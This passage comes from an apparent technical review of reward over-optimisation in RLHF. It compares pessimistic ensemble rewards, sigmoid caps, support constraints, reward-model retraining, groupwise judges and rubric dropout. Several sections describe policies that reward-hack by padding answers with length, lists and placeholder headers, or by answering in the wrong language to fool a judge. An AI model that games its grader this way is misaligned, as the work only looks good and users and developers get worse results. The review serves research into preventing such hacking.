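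Testing the judge on mathematics with an answer key leaves out the harder case of essays and advice. A math answer is either right or wrong, so a probability of 50% can only reflect the judge's uncertainty, but for an essay or advice it may be the correct prediction because readers disagree. Lists, length and a confident tone can also sway human raters and reward models, but they don't affect whether a final answer matches the key. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference pairs, the judge did worse than an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters, with a Brier score of 0.160 against 0.079.

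A comparable test for open-ended preferences would need new human comparisons of the policy's responses at several stages of training. Each pair would need several raters, because one rater's choice isn't enough to tell whether the responses were evenly matched or the reward model missed a clear winner.

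## Whether cautious or capped rewards help the policy

If a reward model scores some unfamiliar responses too high, developers can protect the policy by lowering the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain, an approach known as pessimism. If the scores have flattened instead, pessimism can remove the remaining signal. In the example of the four answers about the sky, shrinking the scores to a tenth left the correct answer only 0.3 points ahead of the wrong one. If the correct answer were also less familiar, and its penalty were 0.35 points larger than the wrong answer's, the wrong answer would rank first.

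The pessimism penalty matters only when it differs between responses to the same prompt, because the baseline cancels any amount subtracted from all of them. It therefore discourages responses that are less familiar than the policy's other responses to that prompt, which tends to keep the policy near its starting point. Once all the responses are about equally unfamiliar, the penalty has little effect, whether their scores are inflated or flat.

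### Three rules for combining scores

Most pessimistic methods replace the score with the score minus λ times an estimate of its uncertainty, where λ sets the degree of caution. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the scores R₁ to R_k of an ensemble into one reward:

mean = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

worst case = the lowest of R₁ to R_k

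uncertainty-weighted = mean − λ × variance of R₁ to R_k.

The table applies them to a familiar response A and an unfamiliar response B, each scored by three reward models.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.1, 2.0, 3.0 |
| Variance | 0.007 | 1.447 |
| Mean | 1.10 | 1.70 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| Worst case | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The mean ranks B first, and both cautious rules rank A first. The cautious rules avoid an error if two of the models overrate B, but they reject the better answer if the third model underrates it.

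The worst-case rule also works only if the models' scores are comparable. If an arbitrary constant puts all of one model's scores for a prompt 5 points below the others', the lowest score always comes from that model, and the ensemble gives no more protection than a single reward model.

### Coste's experiments with ensembles

Coste and colleagues repeated the OpenAI experiment with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. The five members of each ensemble were trained on the same 46,000 prompts and differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. In one version of the data, the researchers reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

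They first used the 44-million-parameter proxies to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. The ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% with the noisy labels, though these percentages depend on where zero lies on the gold scale. Neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy, which suggests that some members overrated the chosen responses while others did not. If the scores had only been too close together, the cautious rules would have had much less to correct.

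With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not prevent it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the final gold score. With a single reward model, preventing it took a coefficient of 0.2, which clearly lowered that score. On the noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised their mean, but only by about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty with λ = 0.1, so the variance penalty kept the policy away from responses on which the members disagreed.

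All five ensemble members started from the same pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues later showed that the members of such ensembles share many errors. In a larger test, reported in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with 7 billion parameters against ensembles of four, and both cautious rules still led to over-optimisation.

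### How large the penalty should be

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average E runs over the scores the reward model considers possible, such as those of an ensemble's members. The formula describes an imagined opponent who shifts belief towards low scores but pays β for each unit of KL divergence from the original belief. A large β makes this too expensive, and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the opponent can put all the belief on the lowest score, and the result is the worst case. For response B, the effective reward is 1.01 at β = 1 and 0.15 at β = 0.05.

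If the possible scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes

mean − variance / (2β),

which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues use the policy's own KL coefficient as β, so developers would no longer have to tune λ. They recommend this version for small ensembles, which cannot reliably estimate the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance has a relative error of about 71% with five members.

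At realistic KL coefficients, however, the recommended penalty is very large. At β = 0.05, response B would get 1.70 − 14.5 = −12.8, although no member scored it below 0.1. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can fall below every member's score when β is small. At the KL coefficient of 0.01 used by Coste and colleagues, λ would be 50, which is 500 times the 0.1 they used in the comparison above. Hahami and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that a tuned λ compensates for badly calibrated variances. They also allow the two coefficients to differ, but this makes tuning necessary again. The paper clarifies what each rule assumes, but it contains no experiments and so doesn't establish how cautious a developer should be.

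Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, limit the policy's movement more tightly on responses with uncertain scores instead of subtracting a penalty. In a simulation with 1,000 possible responses, the average true reward was about the same as with an ordinary limit (4.644 against 4.643), but its standard deviation across repeated runs fell from 0.13 to 0.04. The two limits performed almost alike when the uncertainty varied little between responses. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that their policy is less likely to end up worse than the starting one. But the proof assumes that the reward model's errors are independent from one response to the next, so it doesn't cover a bias toward length or lists that affects many responses. The proof also gives the cautious policy less room to move, which alone reduces risk.

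*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* applies cautious rewards within GRPO. In its main example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good response scores 8, and a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The group of four responses averages 9, so GRPO gives the good response an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66.

1. Estimate the noise variance nᵢ of each score from the width of its uncertainty interval.
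2. Subtract the average noise variance from the group's variance, which leaves the signal variance s.
3. Divide each response's distance from the group mean by √s, then multiply it by s/(s + nᵢ).

If the noise variance is 100 for the long response and 1 for the others, the long response's advantage falls to +0.40. The good response's advantage also falls, to −0.22, because the method still uses the ordinary mean, which the score of 20 has raised. The method therefore pushes the policy less strongly towards the bad response but still pushes it away from the good one.

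When a group's scores are so flat that the estimated noise exceeds their total variance, s drops to almost zero, and so do the advantages. This stops GRPO from magnifying meaningless differences, but the policy learns almost nothing from the group.

In the abstract, the researchers report less reward hacking, but their experiments only test predictions of existing ratings. On the half of the examples with the lowest estimated uncertainty, their method explained 0.543 of the variance on one dataset and 0.985 on another, compared with 0.527 and 0.955 for the best alternative. They leave tests of policy training to future work.

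*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers rewards when people disagree, as well as when data is lacking. This makes the policy avoid subjects that divide raters, even familiar ones.

### A cap on the reward

The sigmoid reward of Fu and colleagues, described in the introduction, limits the gain from very high scores without estimating uncertainty. The reference answer comes from the starting policy, so training begins on the steepest part of the curve. An overrated response 8 points above the reference then receives a reward only 0.047 higher than a good response 3 points above it, instead of 5 points higher.

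Separate experiments tested the cap and the centring on Gemma2-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, using PPO and about 33,000 examples. Capping the raw reward reduced reward hacking, and a lower cap reduced it more. Sigmoid (S-shaped) rewards centred on the reference answer consistently gave higher win rates than uncentred ones. Shifting the sigmoid to the right, so that it was nearly flat at the start, slowed early learning and later allowed reward hacking. One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten.

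Each policy trained for one pass through the data. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then compared its answers on AlpacaEval with the starting policy's answers, which had an average length of 899. The table gives length-adjusted win rates.

| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 1,073 |
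| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping probably failed because its upper limit follows the running mean, so the limit rises with the inflated scores. During a second pass through the data, win rates fell for the weight-averaged and rescaled rewards but stayed high for the sigmoid.

Part of the sigmoid's benefit may come from making the KL penalty relatively stronger. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25, so at a fixed KL coefficient the penalty is at least four times as strong relative to the score. In the same experiments, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate of the policy trained on the raw reward. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid barely improves the best checkpoint of a run. Its main advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, so developers don't have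 to stop training at exactly the right moment.

The benefit was also smaller with GRPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the raw reward and ended near 0.62 with the sigmoid. On Qwen3-4B, the raw reward did slightly better than the sigmoid, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues suggest that the sigmoid mainly stabilises PPO's reward-predicting network, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which may undo much of the cap.

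| Lead over the reference | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid reward | 0.9933 | 0.9975 | 0.9991 | 0.9997 |
| GRPO advantage | −1.64 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

The rewards differ by less than 0.007, yet the advantages are full-sized and still favour the highest score.

A chosen cap and accidental flattening both weaken the reward signal, but in different places. The sigmoid leaves differences near the reference answer almost intact and compresses only large leads, in a known way that preserves the order of the responses. Accidental flattening depends on how unfamiliar a response is, so it can hide the difference between a terrible answer and a good one. Experiments by Fu and colleagues also give some support for the position of the cap. The reward model's predicted probability that a policy's answer would beat the reference answer matched the judged win rate up to about 0.8, which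 corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 points, and the match weakened above that.

The cap does weaken the training signal for a policy that keeps improving. Once nearly all its answers score far above the reference, an excellent answer gets hardly more reward than a good one, even if the reward model scores them differently. The cap also doesn't correct errors near the reference, where the curve is steep, so the policy can still gain reward by learning a flaw that the reward model overrates by half a point.

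### Keeping the policy where there are data

Dai and colleagues penalise departures from the reward model's training data directly. Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization, trains the reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token of the responses in its training data. If a token has zero probability under those predictions, the method treats it as unsupported and assigns it the lowest possible value, so PPO trains the policy to avoid it. Language models give every token some probability, so in practice a developer has to choose a probability cutoff.

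A variance penalty also lowers the reward of familiar responses when the ensemble members disagree about them. The support-based penalty changes the value of a response only if the response or its likely continuations contain unsupported tokens. The policy can therefore move far from its starting point within the region the data covers, whereas a KL penalty discourages movement in every direction.

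The researchers tested whether support indicates reliability by comparing responses produced during training with the starting policy's responses to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the responses were fully supported, and on 58.1% when they contained unsupported tokens. This is some of the clearest evidence that ranking gets worse outside the data. But length may explain part of the gap, because longer responses have more chances to include an unsupported token. If each token had a 99.9% chance of being supported, 26% of 300-token responses and 63% of 1,000-token responses would contain at least one unsupported token.

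They then trained the 7-billion-parameter policy against proxies of three sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. With their method, the gold reward kept rising and ended higher than with plain PPO, a KL penalty or either cautious ensemble rule. The number of unsupported tokens stayed low with their method but rose sharply when other methods over-optimised.

They also prove that the policy improves steadily until it reaches the best policy within the supported region. "Best" here means best according to the learned reward, so the proof does not cover reward errors on familiar responses. A text can also be unfamiliar as a whole even if every token is a plausible continuation, as with an answer that repeats its advice ten times. If some unsupported responses are excellent, the policy never learns them.

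### Low scores by default

Developers can choose training data that teach the reward model to give low scores when it lacks knowledge, instead of adding a penalty. Kang and colleagues did this for biographies and plot summaries in their study of hallucination. Llama 2 7B wrote the responses, and an automatic fact-checker labeled them, with +2 for each true statement and −3 for each false one. The researchers then used these labels to train a reward model built on the same language model. Because both models had the same gaps in knowledge, the responses that the reward model could not check were mostly wrong and had low labels, so it learned to score such responses low.

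The default matters because the policy can choose whether to include a doubtful statement. Under these labels, a statement with probability p of being true earns 5p − 3 points on average, so including it raises the reward only if p is above 60%. If the reward model gives unknown statements an 80% probability of being true, each one adds 1 point. If it gives them 20%, each one subtracts 2 points, and the policy does better to leave them out. A low default can therefore guide the policy towards saying less, even when the reward model has no relevant information.

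The table gives the average share of true statements after each kind of training. The ordinary reward model learned from responses written by GPT-3.5.

| | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47% | 45% |
| Ordinary reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Low-default reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two trained policies made about the same number of true statements, but the second made far fewer false ones. Its answers on unfamiliar subjects became less informative, which is good for factual writing but could be bad for creative work or research. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the low default, because the second reward model had learned from responses more like the policy's own, which should have made it more accurate in general.

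### Conservative training that seemed to backfire

*Pessimism's Paradox* presents evidence that caution before reinforcement learning makes later reward hacking worse. The researchers trained three copies of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO, at β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. A higher β should keep the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each copy on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward, and measured true performance as the share of correct answers.

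The researchers measured damage by adding up, over training, how far the relative gain in the proxy reward exceeded the relative gain in accuracy. The total rose with β, from 31 to 43 to 146. They recommend that developers use moderate conservatism, and they estimate from a fitted curve that the limit is β = 1.08.

This is weak evidence because it comes from only three settings, with no repeated runs or error bars. Three unrelated results would appear in increasing order one time in six. The KL penalty in the second stage also depended on β, so the three runs differed in more than their starting points. The fitted curve's perfect fit adds no evidence, because the curve has three free parameters and passes through only three points.

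The result may be an artifact of how damage was measured. The measure divides accuracy by first-step accuracy plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the low-β run, the gap between the two gains reached about −3 million, which is the value the formula gives if no answers were correct at the first step and about 36% were correct later. Because the measure counts negative gaps as zero, the low-β run would then look nearly harmless whenever it got any answers right.

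The other measurements also don't support the proposed explanation that conservative training narrows the policy's range of responses and pushes them away from the reward models' data. The range, measured by entropy, was almost the same in all three copies. A higher β brought the responses closer to the reward models' data, even though scores for the same response differed more between reward models.

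Even if the result were sound, it would not count against cautious rewards, because the experiment trained every copy of the policy on the plain average of the reward models' scores. It varied how closely the policy stayed to its starting point before reinforcement learning. The result does raise a reasonable doubt about whether a policy that starts close to the reward model's data is safe to optimise without further precautions.

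### Labelling uncertain responses instead

Cautious rewards penalize uncertain scores, which keeps the policy from exploiting them. But if the policy stops producing the responses that the reward model cannot score reliably, raters never see those responses and the scores stay uncertain. A good but unfamiliar style of answer can then remain penalized indefinitely.

The alternative is to find such responses and have people label them. In the previous section's Bayesian example, a response with features (0, 1) had an uncertainty of 1.00 because no training pair differed in the second feature. One labelled pair that differed in it would reduce the uncertainty to 0.71, and ten would reduce it to 0.30. Another hundred pairs that differed only in the first feature would not reduce it.

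Hahami and colleagues' framework includes an optimistic counterpart to the cautious formula, β log E[exp(r/β)], which raises the reward of uncertain responses. At β = 1, it gives response B a value of 2.25, well above its mean of 1.70. It makes sense to use this formula to choose responses for labelling, because B might be much better than A and a rater can find out. But using it as the reward for training without new labels would make the policy produce the responses the reward model is most likely to have overrated.

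Developers can combine caution and curiosity by training the policy on a cautious reward while sending uncertain responses to raters. The raters' choices then determine whether developers should remove the penalty on a kind of response or lower its score. Labels on responses that people simply disagree about would be largely wasted, so the uncertainty estimate has to distinguish missing data from disagreement. The policy also has to sample widely enough to produce unfamiliar responses, which a strong penalty discourages. If no new labels are coming, curiosity adds risk without any benefit, so caution is the better choice.

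If every model in an ensemble gives flattened scores to unfamiliar responses, the ensemble shows little disagreement on them. A cautious reward then barely penalizes those responses, and a search for disagreement misses them. To find such cases, developers would have to send raters some responses chosen at random or for their distance from the training data.

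## Whether fresh data or other graders remove the problem

Cautious rewards and caps leave the reward model unchanged. A more direct remedy is to change it, on the view that flattened scores, inflated scores and errors among the best answers all arise because the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes. Ackermann and colleagues explain over-optimisation this way. Experiments by Singhal and colleagues give some support, because a reward model that received new gold labels during training stayed accurate while a fixed one got worse.

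### New labels for new responses

Developers can update the reward model as the policy changes by having people compare the policy's latest responses and retraining the reward model on their choices. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues collected these labels continuously while the policy trained. This produced their best summaries, but it complicated the software and made label quality hard to control, so they recommended collecting labels in batches. Meta did this for Llama 2 (2023), having raters compare responses from the latest models and retraining the reward model before each new round of policy training. It collected more than a million comparisons in all.

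New labels are expensive and slow to collect, and they cover only what the policy writes at the time. Suppose a fault appears in one response in 10,000. A batch of 5,000 pairs will contain about one example, too few to teach the reward model much. If the reward model scores responses with this fault one point above all others, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 multiplies their odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and writes them 69% of the time. Raters will see the fault in the next batch, after the policy has already learned it.

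New labels also cannot correct errors that the raters themselves make, such as preferring confident answers whether or not these are right.

### Reweighting the old pairs

Ackermann and colleagues avoid new labels by retraining the reward model on the old pairs, with more weight on pairs that the current policy is likely to write. For a prompt x with preferred response y₊ and rejected response y₋, the weight is

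w = π(y₊ | x) · π(y₋ | x) / (π₀(y₊ | x) · π₀(y₋ | x)),

where π is the current policy and π₀ the starting one. The formula doesn't need the probability that a rater prefers y₊, because this is the same whichever policy wrote the pair and therefore cancels. In the example of the four answers about the sky, the first update raises the weight of a pair containing A and B from 1 to 1.8 and lowers that of a pair containing C and D to 0.4.

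The average weighted loss on pairs from the starting policy equals the average ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy. With unlimited data, minimising the weighted loss therefore finds the reward model that best fits pairs from the current policy, a property called consistency. Ordinary training on the old pairs generally lacks this property. With N pairs, the upper bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so if the largest weight doubles, keeping the same bound requires four times as many pairs.

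The weights can become very large. If the current policy assigns every token 1.02 times the probability that the starting policy did, a pair of 300-token responses has a weight of 1.02⁶⁰⁰, or about 145,000. A few pairs would then dominate the training.

A weight also can't help if the relevant pair isn't in the data. Suppose the starting policy used some style once in 10,000 responses and the current policy uses it half the time. A pair of responses in that style would have a weight of 25 million, but only one pair in 100 million contains two of them. A dataset of 100,000 pairs has a 0.1% chance of including one. The consistency proof requires only that the starting policy could have written every response, which is true of any language model but doesn't ensure that a finite dataset contains the relevant pairs.

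In the researchers' toy problem with points on a plane, the full weights worked well, and the policy came close to the optimum after three rounds. For language models, they raised each weight to the power 0.001 to keep training stable, so a weight of 145,000 becomes 1.012. They also capped the largest weights. The retrained reward model therefore treats all the old pairs almost equally.

The policies nevertheless improved. On summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, averaged over three runs. With 2.8 billion parameters, the figures were 75.4% and 47.3%. The gains on a chatbot task were only 3 to 4 points.

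Much of the gain probably came from another change, which was to measure the KL penalty from the latest policy after each round instead of from the starting one. This lets the policy move further. In a comparison with one run per variant, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. None of the variants retrained the reward model with equal weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether the weights helped. Win rates also showed no clear trend when the researchers varied the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03.

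Old labels can also help a reward model score new responses if it represents both kinds of text in the same way. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, trained a reward model on labelled text while adjusting its internal representations until a second network could hardly distinguish labelled from unlabelled text. For legal questions translated into Korean, accuracy rose from 60% to 68%, close to the 69% of a reward model trained on Korean labels. The method worked less well when the task itself became harder. When a model trained on ratings of short arguments scored long essays, its correlation with the true ratings rose from 0.52 to 0.58, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on essay ratings. The method may therefore help more with new wording than with new kinds of quality.

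### Reading the policy's internal states

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) let the reward model use the numbers that the policy computes internally for each token of a response.

1. The policy writes a group of responses, and the system saves its last-layer internal states.
2. The reward model computes its usual summary of each response, then uses a small attention module to extract relevant information from the policy's states.
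3. It mixes the two and converts the result into a score. The policy's states get no weight at first and more as training proceeds.
4. After the policy update, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses in each group serve as a new preferred and rejected pair. Only the attention module and the final scoring layer learn from these pairs, which keeps the cost low.

Huang and colleagues report that reward models often gave nearly identical scores to all the responses in a group, especially late in training. This agrees with the narrowing measured in the MetaRM experiments. But they say the responses had also become more alike, so their observation doesn't establish flattening either.

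To counter the bunching, they add a second term to the loss. It standardises the scores in each group, converts them into probabilities with the softmax function and penalises the entropy of the result, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. Standardising removes the overall scale of the gaps between scores, so multiplying every gap by ten would leave the term unchanged, although they describe it as enlarging the gaps. The term instead favours one high score with the rest tied, which for four responses gives an entropy of 0.79, compared with 1.01 for evenly spaced scores.

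The results are still good. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.4% with a fixed reward model, 31.0% when only the scoring layer was updated during training, and 34.5% with the full method. Removing the entropy term from the full method lowered the win rate to 32.3%. Replacing the policy's states with random noise lowered it to 25.4%, so the states carry useful information.

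It is less clear whether the method corrects errors. The new pairs use the reward model's own ranking as the label, so an overrated response that scores highest is labeled as good. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that training on such pairs left average accuracy almost unchanged. Huang and colleagues report a rise in accuracy from 72.3% to 78.6%, perhaps because the policy's states add information. However, they measured it on a standard test set rather than on the trained policy's responses.

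### Searching for mis-scored responses

Developers can look for the reward model's errors before the policy finds them. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) present REFORM, a method that uses the reward model's own scores to guide the search. To find good responses that score too low, they take a language model already trained to behave well and steer its choice of tokens towards low reward. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (2025), a warning about making a bomb scores low when the alarming words are in capitals. They also look for bad responses that score too high, and retrain the reward model on what they find.

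On two datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness, the reward model's robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average, and it judged ordinary responses as well as before. Policies trained on the corrected reward model relied less on spurious features, but the quality of their responses stayed the same rather than improving.

The search depends on the well-behaved model for its labels. If steering makes that model write something bad, the method will train the reward model to score it highly. The search also covers only responses that today's models can readily write, which may not include those a policy would write after thousands more updates.

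### Judging translations side by side

A language model judge used in place of the reward model also saturates. In the translation tests by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 gave the top mark to between 19% and 47% of candidates, depending on the test set, when it marked each one alone. When it was given all the candidates for a sentence together, the share fell to between 3% and 13%. This drop was sharper than the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro described in the introduction.

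Joint marking also improved the rankings. Gemini's average accuracy rose from 56% to 70% and DeepSeek's from 52% to 68%. The largest gains came on a set of idioms, slang and technical terms, where the judge had to rank an expert's translation above a machine's. Gemini's accuracy there rose from 51% to 89%. The measure counts a tie as an error unless the reference scores also tie, so some of the improvement comes from breaking ties.

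Because large judges are too slow for training, the researchers built GRRM, a groupwise judge with 7 billion parameters. It reads up to four translations at once, compares them in writing, ranks them and gives each a score. They first trained it on about 19,000 groups of Chinese and English translations that Gemini had scored one group at a time. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for matching the order of Gemini's scores and the gaps between them.

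The researchers used GRRM and two alternatives trained on Chinese and English to train a translation policy of the same size. A separate language model then scored the translations out of 100.

| Grader | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
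| Judge marking one at a time | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

A score ceiling alone cannot explain these results. The judge that scored translations one at a time worked almost as well as GRRM for translation into English. It failed on the other tasks because the policy learned to answer in English when asked for another language, and the judge did not penalise this enough. The judge's rewards came close to the maximum early in training, partly because its scores were inflated. The policy trained with the Bradley-Terry model, which has no score ceiling, also tended to write English when it should not have.

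Groupwise marking also has drawbacks. Yang and colleagues designed the judge to look for finer distinctions when the candidates are similar. This helps if the distinctions are real, but otherwise it magnifies noise, much as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does. The judge may also give a high mark to the best of several bad translations, and its accuracy may fall for groups larger than those in its training data.

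### Narrow scores for videos

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RewardVerse*, found that models that score generated videos often use only a small part of the scale. On a scale of 1 to 5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave 240 videos an average score of 4.75, with a standard deviation of 0.20, while the human average was 3.65. The two videos in a pair received different scores in only 58 of 240 pairs.

Much of the missing information was still inside the model. The researchers averaged the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, instead of using the number it wrote. The two scores then differed in 239 of the 240 pairs, and the model ranked 79.5% of those 239 correctly. The written scores give about 60% if each tie counts as half right. Some apparent flattening in language model judges therefore comes from how developers read out the score, and they can remove it without retraining.

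Adding a rubric to this method raised the standard deviation of its scores from 0.26 to 0.47, but accuracy fell to 75.4%. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a rubric instead reduced the standard deviation from 1.50 to 1.16, while the scores' correlation with human ratings rose from 0.49 to 0.59. In video models, as in the MetaRM experiments, a wide spread of scores is therefore not a sign of good judgement.

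Training helped more than the rubric alone. RewardVerse learns to write a rubric for each request and to score videos with it. Its loss compares the gap between two videos' scores with the gap between their human ratings. After training on 480 pairs, the standard deviation of the scores rose from 0.46 to 1.33, and their correlation with human ratings rose from 0.24 to 0.51. Using RewardVerse as the reward for a video generator raised measured image quality from 0.640 to 0.653.

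Tang and colleagues also found that most of the six existing video reward models they examined gave narrow or shifted scores. They did not measure how unfamiliar the videos were to each model, so the finding is about narrow scales in general, not the effect of distribution shift.

### Rubrics that change at every step

A fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed target. In *Rubric Dropout*, GPT-4o-mini graded an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy against medical rubrics to produce the proxy score, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the gold score on a separate set of health questions. The gold score peaked near step 240 and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

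Nearly all the proxy judge's errors were false acceptances. At step 600, it accepted 41.5% of the criteria although the gold judge rejected them, and rejected only 2.5% that the gold judge accepted. Late responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure without adding content. The average reward on the training prompts had also reached 98%, which left little room for differences between responses.

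The proposed remedy removes a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All responses to a prompt are graded on the same reduced rubric, which keeps their scores comparable. The table gives the highest gold score and the average over steps 400 to 600, both in per cent.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
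| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the gold score on the science questions still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A developer who could identify the best moment to stop training would gain little from dropout, particularly on the medical questions.

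The medical gains may also be due to chance, since nearly every result comes from a single run. The researchers ran only one setting twice, a 4-billion-parameter policy with half the medical criteria dropped. Its late gold scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, against 23.2% without dropout, so the second run showed no benefit. The science gains for the larger policy are about twice the difference between those two runs.

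The researchers suggest, as an intuition rather than an established explanation, that dropout works by making narrow advantages unreliable. Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 4 points spread equally over four criteria. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first and 1 for the second. The policy therefore gets a noisier signal for tricks that satisfy one criterion than for broad improvements.

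Dropout is less effective when criteria repeat each other. If three criteria measure the same thing, at least one remains 87.5% of the time under 50% dropout. Dropping similar criteria together reduces this to 50%, and in the researchers' comparisons it raised late gold scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most lowered the late medical score to 27.0%, possibly because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

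### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can replace the learned grader. It can compare a mathematical answer with a key, run tests on code, check a formal proof or count the words in a reply. Unfamiliar phrasing does not change the result as long as the program can find the answer. These checks can still pass flawed work, since tests can miss a bug and a correct answer can follow from bad reasoning.

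*Rubric Dropout* names medical advice and explanations of a research field as tasks without a ground truth to check against. Translation and most writing are similar, because many different responses can be good. Developers can still check some properties of the responses, such as whether a translation is in the right language. That check would have caught the failure in the GRRM experiments.

In its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek said it used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks because learned reward models were open to reward hacking and took substantial resources to retrain. It used learned reward models for general helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

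Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a way to keep a learned grader up to date. The language model judges its own responses against written rubrics, and the developers continually update this judge using the policy's latest attempts at tasks that a program can check. This avoids new human labels, but it depends on improvements in judging mathematics and code carrying over to essays and advice.
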